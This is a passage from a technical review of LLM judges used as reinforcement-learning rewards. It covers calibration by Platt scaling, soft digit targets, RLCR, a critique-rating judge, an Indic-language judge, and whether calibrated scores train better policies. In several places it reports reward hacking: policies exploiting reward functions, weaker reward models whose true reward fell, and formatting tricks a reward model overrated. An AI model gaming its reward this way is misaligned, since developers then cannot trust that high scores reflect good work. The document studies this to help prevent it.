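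The judge in the previous section's example gave 0.9 to four answers (three correct), 0.7 to four (two correct) and 0.3 to two (none correct). Fitting Platt scaling to these ten answers gives $a \approx 1.27$ and $b \approx -1.42$, which changes the scores to 0.80, 0.41 and 0.08. The actual shares of correct answers are 0.75, 0.50 and 0. Because the fit adjusts only two numbers, it can't match all three shares, but it needs few labels and is hard to overfit.

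If $a$ is positive, the answers stay in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, though the advantages in GRPO can. The conversion also applies the same formula to every text, so it can't correct both a judge's leniency toward fluent nonsense and its harshness toward clumsy but correct answers. The fit also goes out of date, because $b$ partly reflects the share of correct answers in the labeled set, and that share changes as the policy learns.

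Sahoo and colleagues give the conversion more to work with. They keep the judge frozen but use its written explanation as well as its score. A language model can represent a text as a long list of numbers, called an embedding. If $\phi(e)$ is the embedding of the explanation and $s$ the judge's score, their simplest method predicts the human score as

$$f = \theta^\top \phi(e) + w\,s + c$$

and fits $\theta$, $w$ and $c$ to human ratings by least squares. Setting $\theta = 0$, $w = 1$ and $c = 0$ returns the judge's own score, so in principle the regression should do no worse than the judge. Their method for pairs of answers has the same form as Platt scaling, with an extra term for the explanation. Because the embedding has thousands of entries and the labels may number only in the hundreds, the fit includes a penalty on large weights.

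They tested the method on summaries that people had rated on a seven-point scale. Using 859 of these ratings, the method reduced the mean squared error of Prometheus, a 7-billion-parameter judge model, from 6.35 to 2.63. Fine-tuning Prometheus itself on the human scores reduced the error only to 3.62. But the method's correlation with human scores rose only from 0.317 to 0.323. These results imply that giving every summary the average human score would have produced an error of at most 2.93. So most of the improvement came from correcting the level and spread of the scores, and very little from better distinguishing good summaries from bad ones.

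The explanations were more useful on some other data. On a set of chat responses, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.30 for Prometheus and from 0.22 to 0.29 for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. On pairs in which one response has a serious error hidden by fluent prose, a version that compares the explanations of two separately graded answers raised Llama's accuracy from 61.5% to 80.0%, about the same as a Llama model almost ten times the size. But on a third dataset this version scored 63.5%, while Llama scored 71.0% by simply comparing the two responses.

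A lookup table makes no assumption about the shape of the correction. *SCRIBE* (Jiang and Ferraro, 2026) uses one to train models that solve mathematics problems and call tools. The judge, GPT-5-mini, scores each subgoal of a solution from 0 to 3. For each subgoal type and score, the table records how often the whole task succeeded. If subgoals scored 2 lead to success about as often as those scored 3, the table raises the score of 2.

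This allows a different correction for each type of subgoal, but it takes far more data than Platt scaling. The mathematics problems alone started with 418 types, and with four scores for each, that meant estimating 1,672 frequencies. Final success is also an imperfect label for a subgoal, since a flawless first step gets a low value if the policy tends to make mistakes later. Jiang and Ferraro checked 100 scored subgoals by hand and found no systematic disagreement. Their 4-billion-parameter policy improved from 43.3% to 63.3% on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, but the table was one part of a larger method, so this result doesn't isolate the table's contribution.

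### Training on the probabilities of digits

A judge that writes "7" has usually also put some probability on 6 and 8. As with the averaged ratings that Girrbach and colleagues tested, the developer can use this information by prompting for a single digit and computing the expected rating

$$\hat{d} = \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,p_d$$

where $p_d$ is the judge's probability that the next token is the digit $d$. The result is a continuous score, so ties are rare, and the same text always gets the same score because the program doesn't sample anything.

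The expected rating also makes fine-tuning easier, because experts only have to supply ratings, not write out good reasoning for the judge to imitate. But if the training target puts all the probability on the expert's digit, a judge that answers 6 when the expert gave 7 gets the same penalty as one that answers 0. If instead only the expected rating has to match, the judge can produce a rating in the middle of the scale by splitting its probability between the two ends.

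A soft target avoids both problems by spreading the probability over the digits near the expert's rating in a bell curve. Training then minimizes the cross-entropy between the target probabilities $t_d$ and the judge's:

$$L = -\sum_{d=0}^{9} t_d \log p_d$$

This loss is smallest when $p_d = t_d$ for every digit. If the curve has a standard deviation of one digit, an expert rating of 7 becomes a target of about 40% on 7, 24% each on 6 and 8, and 5% each on 5 and 9. At the ends of the scale, half of the curve is missing. With the same width, the target for a rating of 9 averages about 8.5, so even a judge that learns its targets perfectly will use slightly less than the full range.

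### A judge of philosophical arguments

In August 2026, *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* applied soft targets to a task with no answer key. The judge reads a position on a subject such as ethics, decision theory or AI safety, then a critique of it, and rates how good the critique is.

The ratings come from Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025), in *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments*. They argue that people can often agree on whether an objection is good even when they can't agree on the underlying question. One position in the dataset is that a moral conclusion can be derived from purely factual premises. Its premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie ought to marry Madeline and that everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true, and its conclusion is that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

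One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". Three experts gave it overall ratings of 0, 0 and 0.05, because a report of what someone believes is a factual claim. Another critique is that the second premise is the moral one, because it implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia thinks they ought to do. The experts gave this one 0.95, 1 and 1. Claude Opus 4, an Anthropic model, wrongly accepted the first critique and gave it 0.9 for strength.

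The dataset has 951 rated critiques, and rating even a short one takes 5 to 15 minutes. Cooper and colleagues measure a judge by its weighted pairwise ranking error. For each pair of critiques of the same position, the error is zero if the judge orders them as the human expert did, and otherwise grows in proportion to the difference between the expert's two ratings. Swapping critiques that the expert rated 0.9 and 0.1 adds eight times as much error as swapping ones rated 0.5 and 0.4. They average the error over the pairs for each position, then over positions. The error depends only on the order of the judge's scores, so a low error doesn't show that the judge is calibrated.

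Before fine-tuning, the researchers tested how much worse a judge performs when it rates in one pass, without written reasoning. They used Qwen 3.6-27B, an open model from Alibaba, and Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic doesn't provide the probabilities for Opus, so the researchers switched off its extended thinking and averaged eight ratings between 0 and 99 to get its one-pass rating.

| Ranking error | One pass | Reasoning first, average of three runs |
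|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.6-27B | 0.1082 | 0.0997 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.0651 | 0.0501 |

Reasoning lowered Qwen's error by 8% and Opus's by 23%. The researchers planned to train Qwen, so they accepted its slightly higher error without reasoning and used one pass.

They fine-tuned Qwen with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They repeated the experiment on five different splits of the critiques into training and test sets. The trained judge beat the original on all five, closing about half the gap to Opus 4.8, and it often matched Claude Sonnet 4.5. Both Claude models reasoned first and their scores were averaged over three attempts, while the trained judge used a single pass.

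Most of the gain came from critiques that the expert considered nearly worthless. On one split, the original Qwen had given the model-written ones an average score of 0.72. Fine-tuning cut the share of nearly worthless critiques scored at 0.9 or higher from 29% (model-written) and 10% (human-written) to 0%. Ranking error also improved, which wouldn't have happened if the judge had only learned to avoid the top of the scale.

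The judge may have learned to recognize a style of writing instead of bad reasoning. Cooper and colleagues warn that model-written critiques in their dataset are disproportionately weak, while the long ones the researchers wrote are almost always strong. They suspect that a judge could do well by picking up on these differences alone. To test this, they had the judge rate reworded critiques and Mandarin translations. The improvement survived rewording, so it doesn't depend on exact phrases, but it could still depend on other superficial cues. In Mandarin, the trained judge did worse than the original judge on two of the five splits.

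Part of that weakness probably came from stopping training too early. The main experiments used three passes through the training data. A follow-up on one split used twelve, with 262 critiques instead of 343 because some were held out for validation.

| Ranking error on one split | Original | 3 passes | 12 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.1106 | 0.0758 | 0.0532 |
| Mandarin | 0.0980 | 0.0835 | 0.0547 |

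The longer training halved the original error with fewer than 300 labeled critiques. But this result comes from one split of the data, and Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, so the judge may have learned her particular standards. Nobody has yet used this judge as a reward. Its makers expect reward hacking to be a major challenge when someone does, and with so few training examples, there must be many kinds of bad argument it has never seen.

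### Why rewarding correct verdicts isn't enough

Reinforcement learning lets a judge reason in writing without examples of good reasoning, because the training program only has to compare the final verdict with a label. The obvious reward is 1 for a right verdict and 0 for a wrong one. Suppose the judge also states a probability $q$ that its verdict is right, and the true chance is $p$. The expected reward is

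$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)\cdot 0 = p$$

which doesn't contain $q$. If the judge writes the same verdict twice, once with 55% confidence and once with 99%, both get the same reward and the same advantage. Nothing in the training favors the more accurate number, so the stated confidence can drift anywhere.

A Brier penalty fixes this. The expected penalty, $p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$, expands to $q^2 - 2pq + p$. This equals $(q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$ from the previous section, which is smallest at $q = p$. When the true chance is 0.7, the average penalty is 0.21 for stating 0.7, 0.25 for stating 0.5 and 0.294 for stating 0.99.

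Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, built a training method on this, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). Their model answers a question and states its confidence in the answer. With $c = 1$ for a correct answer and $c = 0$ for a wrong one, the reward is

$$R = c - (q - c)^2$$

The model gets the highest expected reward by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its confidence honestly. The expected reward derived above, $p - (q-p)^2 - p(1-p)$, simplifies to $p^2 - (q-p)^2$. An honest model sets $q = p$ and gets $p^2$, which increases with the probability that the answer is right. Giving an answer it knows to be wrong, with a confidence of 0, is perfectly calibrated but has an expected reward of 0.

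Not every proper scoring rule has this property. With a logarithmic penalty in place of the Brier penalty, an honest model expects a reward of $p + p\log p + (1-p)\log(1-p)$. This is −0.07 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right and 0 for an answer that is certainly wrong, so the model would do better to give a certainly wrong answer and report zero confidence. Damani and colleagues prove that any bounded proper scoring rule works if the bonus for correctness is large enough. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) considers a wider family of rewards, in which the correctness bonus varies with the stated confidence, and reports that models exploit some of them on practical datasets.

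*Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the RLCR reward in a different way. It assumes that users differ in how much risk they accept, so each wants an answer only if the model's confidence is above some threshold. Averaging a reward for respecting the threshold over all thresholds from 0 to 1 gives a correctness reward plus a Brier term. Weighting the thresholds differently gives other proper scoring rules, so a developer who worries most about errors at high confidence can put more weight on high thresholds.

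RLCR worked well in experiments with Qwen2.5-7B. Damani and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples, so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure.

| Training | Accuracy | AUROC | ECE | ECE on six other datasets |
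|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.40 |
| Correctness reward | 63.0% | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Correctness reward, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.66 | 0.07 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.69 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

With the correctness reward alone, the model had an AUROC of 0.50, so its stated confidence was no better than chance at distinguishing right answers from wrong ones. RLCR lowered accuracy by less than one point and almost eliminated the calibration error on HotpotQA. On mathematics, it reduced ECE from 0.26 to 0.10. Its error of 0.21 on unfamiliar datasets was the lowest in the comparison but is still large, which would matter for a judge scoring a policy that keeps producing new kinds of answers. *RL-ARC* (2026) extends the method by having the model state its confidence in its reasoning as well as in its answer.

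In these experiments the model grades its own answers. The separate classifier in the table is closer to a judge because it is a second copy of Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned to predict whether the first model's answers are correct. On HotpotQA, this supervised training came close to RLCR without using reinforcement learning for the confidence scores.

A judge that grades someone else's answer also needs fewer safeguards than RLCR provides, because it must score whatever answer it receives and can't choose to write one that is certainly wrong. If it outputs a single probability that the answer is correct, the Brier penalty is enough, and the correctness bonus adds nothing to the incentive. The logarithmic penalty also becomes safe in this respect, though it still punishes confident mistakes very heavily. Whether a policy learns more from such a judge is a separate question, which Agnihotri and Kapoor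 tested on mathematics problems.

### Rewards that widen the range

The Brier penalty encourages a judge to spread its scores only as far as it can tell answers apart. *Self-Evaluation Is Already There* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2026), which adapts RLCR to open-ended prompts, encourages spread more strongly. The model answers a prompt, then predicts the scores from 0 to 9 that GPT-5.4 will give its answer for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Most answers get middling scores, so a model can earn most of a simple accuracy reward by always predicting something near the average.

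Their first countermeasure is the shape of the reward. If $e$ is the average error as a fraction of the scale, the reward for accurate prediction is $(1-e)^2$ instead of $1-e$. Zhang and colleagues explain the square as extra pressure on large errors, but the arithmetic suggests another reason why it works. Suppose GPT-5.4 is equally likely to give an answer the lowest or the highest score on one attribute. The expected rewards for that attribute are:

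| Reward | Predicting the middle | Predicting the top |
|---|---|---|
| $1-e$ | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| $(1-e)^2$ | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| $1-e^2$, as with the Brier score | 0.75 | 0.50 |

The squared version rewards the model for choosing one end of the scale even when it is uncertain, whereas the Brier version rewards it for giving a score that reflects its uncertainty. A judge trained with $(1-e)^2$ on yes/no labels would maximize its expected reward by giving 1.0 to an answer with a 60% chance of being correct. Its scores would be well spread but badly calibrated, so this is the wrong reward for a developer who wants probabilities.

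The second countermeasure is to balance the training data. Between rounds of reinforcement learning, the method fine-tunes the model on GPT-5.4's actual scores, drawing examples evenly from five score ranges for each attribute so that rare high and low scores get enough weight. When the researchers drew examples at random instead, their measure of agreement with GPT-5.4 fell by 0.020–0.024 on three benchmarks and by 0.009 on a fourth. The full method raised this measure from 0.632 to 0.731 on one of the benchmarks, using only 160 different prompts.

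Balanced data would also help a judge, but it affects calibration. If half the training answers are correct but only 20% of the policy's are, a judge that learned its training data perfectly will give 0.5 to answers that have a 20% chance of being correct. The developer can correct this with Platt scaling by leaving $a$ at 1 and setting $b$ to −1.39, the log-odds of 20%.

### A judge for Indian languages

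*A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (Raj, Pasunuti et al., 2026) describes a judge that combines several of these ideas. The Indian company Gnani.AI published the paper in October 2026. The judge started as a 26-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 4. It reads two responses, reasons in writing, gives each a helpfulness score and then ranks them, with no ties allowed.

To get training data, the researchers had two models respond to each prompt and a third, Gemini Flash, mark its preference on a seven-point scale. This gave them 98,327 labeled pairs in Hindi, Telugu, Tamil and Malayalam. With other data added and each pair shown in both orders, the judge trained on 262,834 examples. The GRPO reward for each judgment has four parts:

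| Part | Reward |
|---|---|
| Ranking the right response higher | +4 |
| Distance from the labels | $-1.2\,H_{1.5}(d_r) - 0.6\,[H_1(d_1) + H_1(d_2)]$ |
| Ranking inconsistent with the two scores | −0.5 |
| Unreadable verdict | −8 |

In the second row, $d_r$ is the error in the ranking, and $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the errors in the two helpfulness scores. $H_\delta$ is the Huber loss, which equals $d^2/2$ for errors up to $\delta$ and grows linearly after that, so a single very wrong label doesn't dominate. A judgment that picks the right response but misses the ranking by 1 and one of the scores by 1 gets $4 - 0.6 - 0.3 = 3.1$. The program limits the total for readable verdicts to between −6 and 4, so even the worst readable verdict scores higher than an unreadable one.

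In 78% of groups, every sampled judgment picked the same response, so the +4 went to all of them or to none and cancelled out of the advantage. Without the distance term, the judge would learn almost nothing from these groups. The remaining differences in reward within them are small, and dividing by the standard deviation would magnify those differences, so Raj and colleagues only subtract the group's mean from each reward.

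They also dealt with range directly, by adjusting the reward according to how evenly the judge used the ranks across a batch. The share of the judge's rankings that would have had to move to another rank to match the distribution of the labels was about 33% before this adjustment and about 8% after it, with no loss of accuracy.

The distance term, which the paper calls calibration, measures how close the judge's scores are to Gemini Flash's ratings. The judge never states how likely it is to be right, so its scores aren't calibrated in the strict sense. Raj and colleagues note that they have not validated the judge against human preferences in Indian languages.

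The judge was good at picking the better response. On RM-Bench, a test of reward models, it scored 90.8, compared with 87.3 for a judge with 235 billion parameters. Most of the advantage came from the hard cases, where the better-written response is worse in substance and the scores were 86.4 and 77.4. On a second benchmark it scored 88.3, but only 83.7 when the researchers limited it to 4,096 tokens, because some judgments hit the limit before reaching a verdict. A developer who caps the judge's output to save money during training may therefore get worse judgments than the benchmark scores suggest.

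The researchers then used the judge as a reward. The policy wrote 16 answers to each prompt, and the researchers arranged them in a ring and had the judge compare each answer with its two neighbors. This took 16 judgments instead of the 120 needed to compare every pair. After this training, the policy scored 13.2 points higher on a programming benchmark and 8.8 points higher on a test of academic knowledge.

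The policy also lost 24–38 points on tests that ask for a short phrase copied from a passage. It usually still found the phrase but wrapped it in a conversational sentence, which lowers the score on these tests. On tasks that called for an answer in English, the share of answers in the right script fell from 98.6% to 24.5%. The researchers trained the policy to match the earlier model's output probabilities, without the judge or any other reward, and this recovered 81% of what it had lost.

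## Whether calibrated rewards train better models

A policy can learn from a badly calibrated judge as long as better answers get higher scores than worse ones. Calibration can help only where training depends on the size of the scores as well as their order. Agnihotri and Kapoor argue that it often does. They say calibrated rewards can be compared across prompts, can represent uncertainty, and turn the training objective into a proper Bayesian update.

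### Where the size of a score matters

The size of the gap between scores matters most with Dr. GRPO, which gives prompts with wider gaps more influence because it doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation. If a judge gives a right and a wrong answer 0.9 and 0.1 on a chemistry question, but 0.55 and 0.45 on an equally clear-cut history question, the chemistry question has eight times as much influence. A calibrated judge that was equally sure about both questions would give them the same gap.

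The size of a score also matters when a developer adds it to other scores. Suppose the reward is a correctness score plus a style score. A right answer gets 0.64 for correctness and 0.3 for style, and a wrong one gets 0.60 and 0.5, so the wrong answer gets the higher total, 1.10 to 0.94. If answers scored 0.64 are right 90% of the time and answers scored 0.60 only 20% of the time, calibration would change the correctness scores to 0.9 and 0.2. The right answer would then get the higher total, 1.20 to 0.70. GRPO can't correct the ranking afterwards because it uses only the total.

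Thresholds raise a similar problem. *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (2026) tests a reward that gives an answer a bonus if it passes an exact check and a judge scores it highly enough. The researchers had to set a separate cutoff for each judge, and used that judge's mean score on the training data. If the judges were calibrated, a developer could use the same cutoff for all of them, such as an 80% chance that the answer is good.

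*Crossing the Reward Bridge* (2025) defines two rewards from the same judge. One is the judge's sampled verdict, which is 0 or 1, and the other is the probability it assigns to "correct". If that probability is 60%, the sampled verdict is 1 in 60% of cases and 0 in the rest, while the second reward is always 0.6. Both rewards have the same average, but using the probability adds no random noise.

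Even perfect calibration doesn't guarantee the right training signal. Let $S$ be the judge's score and $Y$ the outcome of an exact check. Without the division, the average update from the judge differs from the average update from the exact check by

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(S - Y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

where $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the change to the policy's parameters that makes answer $y$ more likely. Calibration ensures that the error $S - Y$ averages zero among answers with the same score. It doesn't ensure this among long answers, or confident ones. Suppose half the answers scored 0.6 are long and right 50% of the time, while the other half are short and right 70% of the time. The judge is calibrated at 0.6, but the policy gets no credit for writing the better kind.

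### Why the order might be enough

GRPO's advantage formula compares each answer with its own group. *GRRM* (2026), which trains translation models, concludes that GRPO mainly needs rewards that rank the answers within a group correctly, and that each wrongly ordered pair pushes the policy in the wrong direction. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that in groups of two, dividing by the standard deviation keeps only the sign of the difference between the rewards, so only the order of the two answers matters.

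A reward still needs enough distinct values to rank answers well. *OmniVerifier-C1* (2026) calculates what fraction of pairs of answers that differ in quality a reward can order if it gives 1 to perfect answers and 0 to all others. With four equally common levels of quality, the fraction is one half, because the reward treats all imperfect answers alike. A graded reward can order every pair. This supports using finer scores, but they needn't be calibrated.

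Platt scaling preserves the order of the scores, so it may change little in training. The correction that Agnihotri and Kapoor fitted to one of their judges ($a = 0.718$, $b = -0.799$) turns scores of 0.9, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.69, 0.55, 0.20 and 0.08. If the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, they change only from +1.12, +0.82, −0.67 and −1.27 to +1.24, +0.69, −0.74 and −1.19. Without that division, the spread of the advantages shrinks by about a quarter, so this group loses influence relative to other groups.

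Choi, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *GOPO*, went further and threw the sizes away. In their method, the best of $G$ answers gets an advantage of +2, the worst gets −2, and the rest lie at equal distances in between:

$$A_i = 2 - (\text{rank}_i - 1)\cdot\frac{4}{G-1}$$

They trained Qwen3 models of 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on summarization, chat and instruction following, using scalar reward models and eight answers per prompt. GPT-5 then compared their answers with those of models trained with ordinary GRPO. For the largest model, the rank-based policy won 52–61% of comparisons on summaries and 46–59% on chat, depending on the training step and sampling temperature. It also matched GRPO's best validation reward in about half as many steps.

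Part of that speed may come from larger updates. According to Choi and colleagues' formula, the random part of the squared gradient is $4(G+1)/(3(G-1))$ times as large as with GRPO, or 1.71 times for $G=8$ answers. A higher learning rate might have given GRPO some of the same benefit.

A more basic limitation is that the discarded sizes came from scalar reward models, which don't output probabilities. The experiment suggests that a policy loses little when training ignores unreliable sizes. Someone would have to repeat the experiment with a calibrated judge to learn whether reliable sizes are worth keeping.

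### Testing the Bayesian argument

The claim about Bayesian updating comes from Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*. Training with a KL term maximizes

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where $\pi_0$ is the reference copy of the policy, KL measures how far $\pi$ has moved from it, and $\beta$ sets how much that movement costs. Now define

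$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\pi_0(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

with $Z$ chosen so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective gives $J(\pi) = \beta \log Z - \beta\,\text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, and the KL term is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. The optimal policy is therefore $\pi^*$. *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) repeats the proof for agents that take a sequence of actions.

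The formula for $\pi^*$ has the form of Bayes' rule, with the old policy as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the likelihood, which measures how strongly the evidence favors each answer. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) describes the reward as specifying a log likelihood.

Suppose the evidence is that the answer meets the criterion, and the judge's calibrated probability of this is $p$. Bayes' rule gives

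$$\pi_0(y \mid x, \text{met}) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\,p(x,y)}{\sum_{y'} \pi_0(y' \mid x)\,p(x,y')}$$

For this to equal $\pi^*$, $e^{r/\beta}$ must be proportional to $p$, so $r = \beta \log p$, plus any constant that depends only on the prompt. Agnihotri and Kapoor's main experiment uses $p$ itself as the reward, which leads to a different policy. The next table shows how much the optimal policy multiplies the odds of the better of two answers, with their KL coefficient of 0.001 and with 0.364, which makes the first row match Bayes' rule.

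| Chances of success | Conditioning on success | $r = p$, $\beta = 0.001$ | $r = p$, $\beta = 0.364$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 9 | about $10^{347}$ | 9 |
| 0.90 and 0.89 | 1.01 | 22,026 | 1.03 |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 2 | 22,026 | 1.03 |

No value of $\beta$ makes the columns agree, because Bayes' rule depends on the ratio of two probabilities, while the optimal policy under the reward $p$ depends on their difference. At $\beta = 0.001$, that policy nearly always gives the answer with the highest score, even if it leads by only 0.01. Calibration therefore doesn't make this objective a Bayesian update on success.

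The correct Bayesian reward also requires less than calibration, since the judge only has to get the ratios between probabilities right within each prompt. If the judge doubles every probability for one prompt, $\log p$ rises by the same amount for every answer, and the normalizing constant $Z$ cancels the factor.

A developer may not want a Bayesian update, because always choosing the answers most likely to succeed can give a higher success rate. Suppose half of a policy's answers have a 90% chance of success and half have a 10% chance. After conditioning on success, the policy would write the better kind 90% of the time and succeed 82% of the time. A policy that always wrote the better kind would succeed 90% of the time. But if the judge wrongly gave 0.99 to a third kind of answer, a policy that maximized the score would write only that kind, while conditioning would raise its frequency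 relative to the 90% answers by a factor of only 1.1.

Real training runs may stop long before the optimum, and then the formula for $\pi^*$ describes the result poorly. *Conditioning Predictive Models* notes that explicit KL penalties often make little difference compared with stopping early, and Korbak and colleagues call their account preliminary.

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive the logarithmic reward and test a version of it. They define a good answer as one that people would prefer to a reference answer. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the probability of this is $\sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$, so their reward is

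$$u = \log \sigma(r - r_{\text{ref}})$$

The transformation keeps the order of the answers to each prompt, so any effect must come from the sizes of the rewards. The researchers trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with PPO, which doesn't standardize rewards within groups, once with the raw reward and once with the transformed one. For helpfulness, they set the reference at the 85th percentile of the starting policy's rewards. Two evaluators not used in training rated the policies trained on the transformed reward as better at every distance from the starting model. These policies also relied less on tricks that the reward model overrated, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to consult a professional.

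This is good evidence that, at least with PPO, training depends on more than how the reward ranks answers. But the gain probably came from the logarithm, which gives little extra reward to answers that are already good. The result is weaker evidence about calibration, because the raw rewards weren't probabilities. The reference value also mattered, since fixing it at zero for every prompt gave worse results than the raw reward.

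Logarithms also change what addition means. If several criteria are independent once the prompt and answer are fixed, the chance that an answer meets all of them is the product of the separate chances, and the logarithm turns the product into a sum:

$$\log p(\text{all met}) = \sum_k \log p_k$$

Multiplying the probabilities of meeting each requirement ranks an answer with chances of 0.7 and 0.7 (product 0.49) above one with 1.0 and 0.4 (product 0.40), whereas adding them gives both answers 1.4. Multiplying suits requirements that are all essential, such as being helpful and harmless. A weighted sum is better for a rubric that gives partial credit.

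### Accurate rewards that hardly vary

A reward can have the right order and still train a policy slowly. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, trace this to reward variance, which they define for one prompt as

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\big[(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))^2\big]$$

The reward variance for a prompt is half the average squared difference between the rewards of two answers sampled from the current policy. "What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher? An Optimization Perspective" proves that the time needed to raise the expected reward by a set amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the variance averaged over prompts. Cutting the variance to a thousandth therefore raises this minimum time tenfold. This happens because the gradient is close to zero and can't grow quickly when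 probable answers get nearly the same reward. The paper also proves, in a simplified model of a policy, that training with a reward that ranks every pair of answers correctly can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that ranks nearly every pair wrong.

Their main experiment used Pythia-2.8B as the policy and treated scores from ArmoRM, a strong reward model, as the truth. They trained five weaker reward models on ArmoRM's preferences. They also built a reward that kept ArmoRM's ranking of the answers but left smaller gaps between their scores, and they put all the rewards on the same scale.

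This compressed reward had a variance of 0.111 and ordered every pair correctly. One of the five weaker models had a variance of 0.630 and ordered only 66% of pairs of the policy's own answers correctly, but the true reward rose significantly faster with it than with the compressed reward. For the first couple of epochs, a weaker model worked better than ArmoRM itself. Across all seven rewards, the gain in true reward after one epoch correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own answers, though these correlations are based on only seven rewards, one of which was deliberately extreme. With longer training, the true reward leveled off sooner under the weaker models and sometimes fell because of reward hacking.

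When a calibrated judge can hardly tell answers apart, it gives them similar scores, so the policy receives only small differences in reward. An overconfident judge with the same information scores the answers further apart and may train the policy faster at first. The developer can compensate for the small differences by raising the learning rate, but only if the scores are too close together on every prompt.

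Variance depends on the policy as well as the reward. When Razin and colleagues tried four public reward models on several starting policies, the best one differed between policies. RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy and produced the largest rise in its own reward, but it was inaccurate, so the true reward didn't rise to match.

Some developers now design rewards for variance. *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards* (2026) requires the reward to vary whenever a group's answers differ in quality, so it keeps the rubric's partial credit.

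### Training with a calibrated judge

Agnihotri and Kapoor's *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, from November 2026, is the most direct test so far. Their judge is a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with a new output layer that gives a probability for each of several named options without writing any text. They asked it whether an answer's final result was correct, averaged its probabilities over both orders of the options, and then applied Platt scaling. They fitted the scaling beforehand on 1,024 labeled answers from four other models and kept it fixed during training.

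The policy, Qwen3-1.7B, trained for 100 steps on 5,584 competition problems from the MATH dataset, using Dr. GRPO with eight answers per problem. The researchers repeated this with four different rewards and kept everything else the same. The "softmax judge" used the original Qwen model with the same prompt, the same averaging and its own Platt scaling, but took its score from the next-token probabilities. The random reward was a coin flip. The researchers included it because earlier research had found that Qwen models can improve at mathematics even with random rewards.

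| Reward | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | MATH500, solved at least once in four tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 72.2% | 11.3% | 9.4% | 85.2% |
| Random | 72.8% | 12.3% | 8.5% | 85.8% |
| Softmax judge | 75.5% | 12.9% | 10.0% | 88.4% |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8% | 16.5% | 10.8% | 88.4% |
| Answer key | 76.9% | 14.4% | 13.1% | 89.2% |

Each policy was scored against answer keys on the 500 held-out problems in MATH500. The policy trained on the calibrated judge's rewards gained 4.65 points over the starting policy (95% confidence interval 3.00 to 6.55) and finished 4.0 points ahead of the policy trained on random rewards. On the hardest problems, its accuracy rose from 44.8% to 51.7%. It did about as well as a policy trained with the answer key, even though the judge had no access to the key: the difference was 0.10 points, with an interval from −1.75 to +1.50. This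 is a strong result for judges as a source of reward, but the judge was about 15 times the size of the policy, and part of the gain may come from a strong model teaching a weak one.

It is much less clear whether calibration contributed. The policy trained with the calibrated judge scored 1.30 points higher than the one trained with the softmax judge, with an interval from −0.50 to +3.10 ($p = 0.16$), from one run of each. Halfway through training, the softmax judge's policy led by 74.8% to 73.9%, but a second evaluation of the calibrated judge's halfway policy gave 74.85%. Agnihotri and Kapoor make no claim about which judge trains the better policy.

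They do show that their judge gave better scores. Each run produced 25,600 answers, and the researchers logged whether each was correct.

| On the policy's own answers | Calibrated judge | Softmax judge |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.074 | 0.141 |
| Brier score | 0.077 | 0.106 |
| AUROC | 0.956 | 0.943 |
| Average score minus share correct | −0.04 to −0.06 | −0.09 to −0.13 |
| Ranked the only correct answer in a group first | 59.3% | 52.3% |

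The better-calibrated judge was also better at ranking, so a real lead in training could have come from the ranking alone. The experiment also didn't include an uncalibrated judge. Both judges had the same kind of calibration, but it carried over less well for the softmax judge.

The softmax judge scored answers too low on average, but some of this error probably did no harm. Subtracting the group's mean removed any part of the error that was equal for every answer in a group. Any part that fell mainly on correct answers narrowed the gap between right and wrong answers, which in Dr. GRPO resembles lowering the learning rate. Better scores could also rarely make a difference, because more than half the groups were entirely right or entirely wrong.

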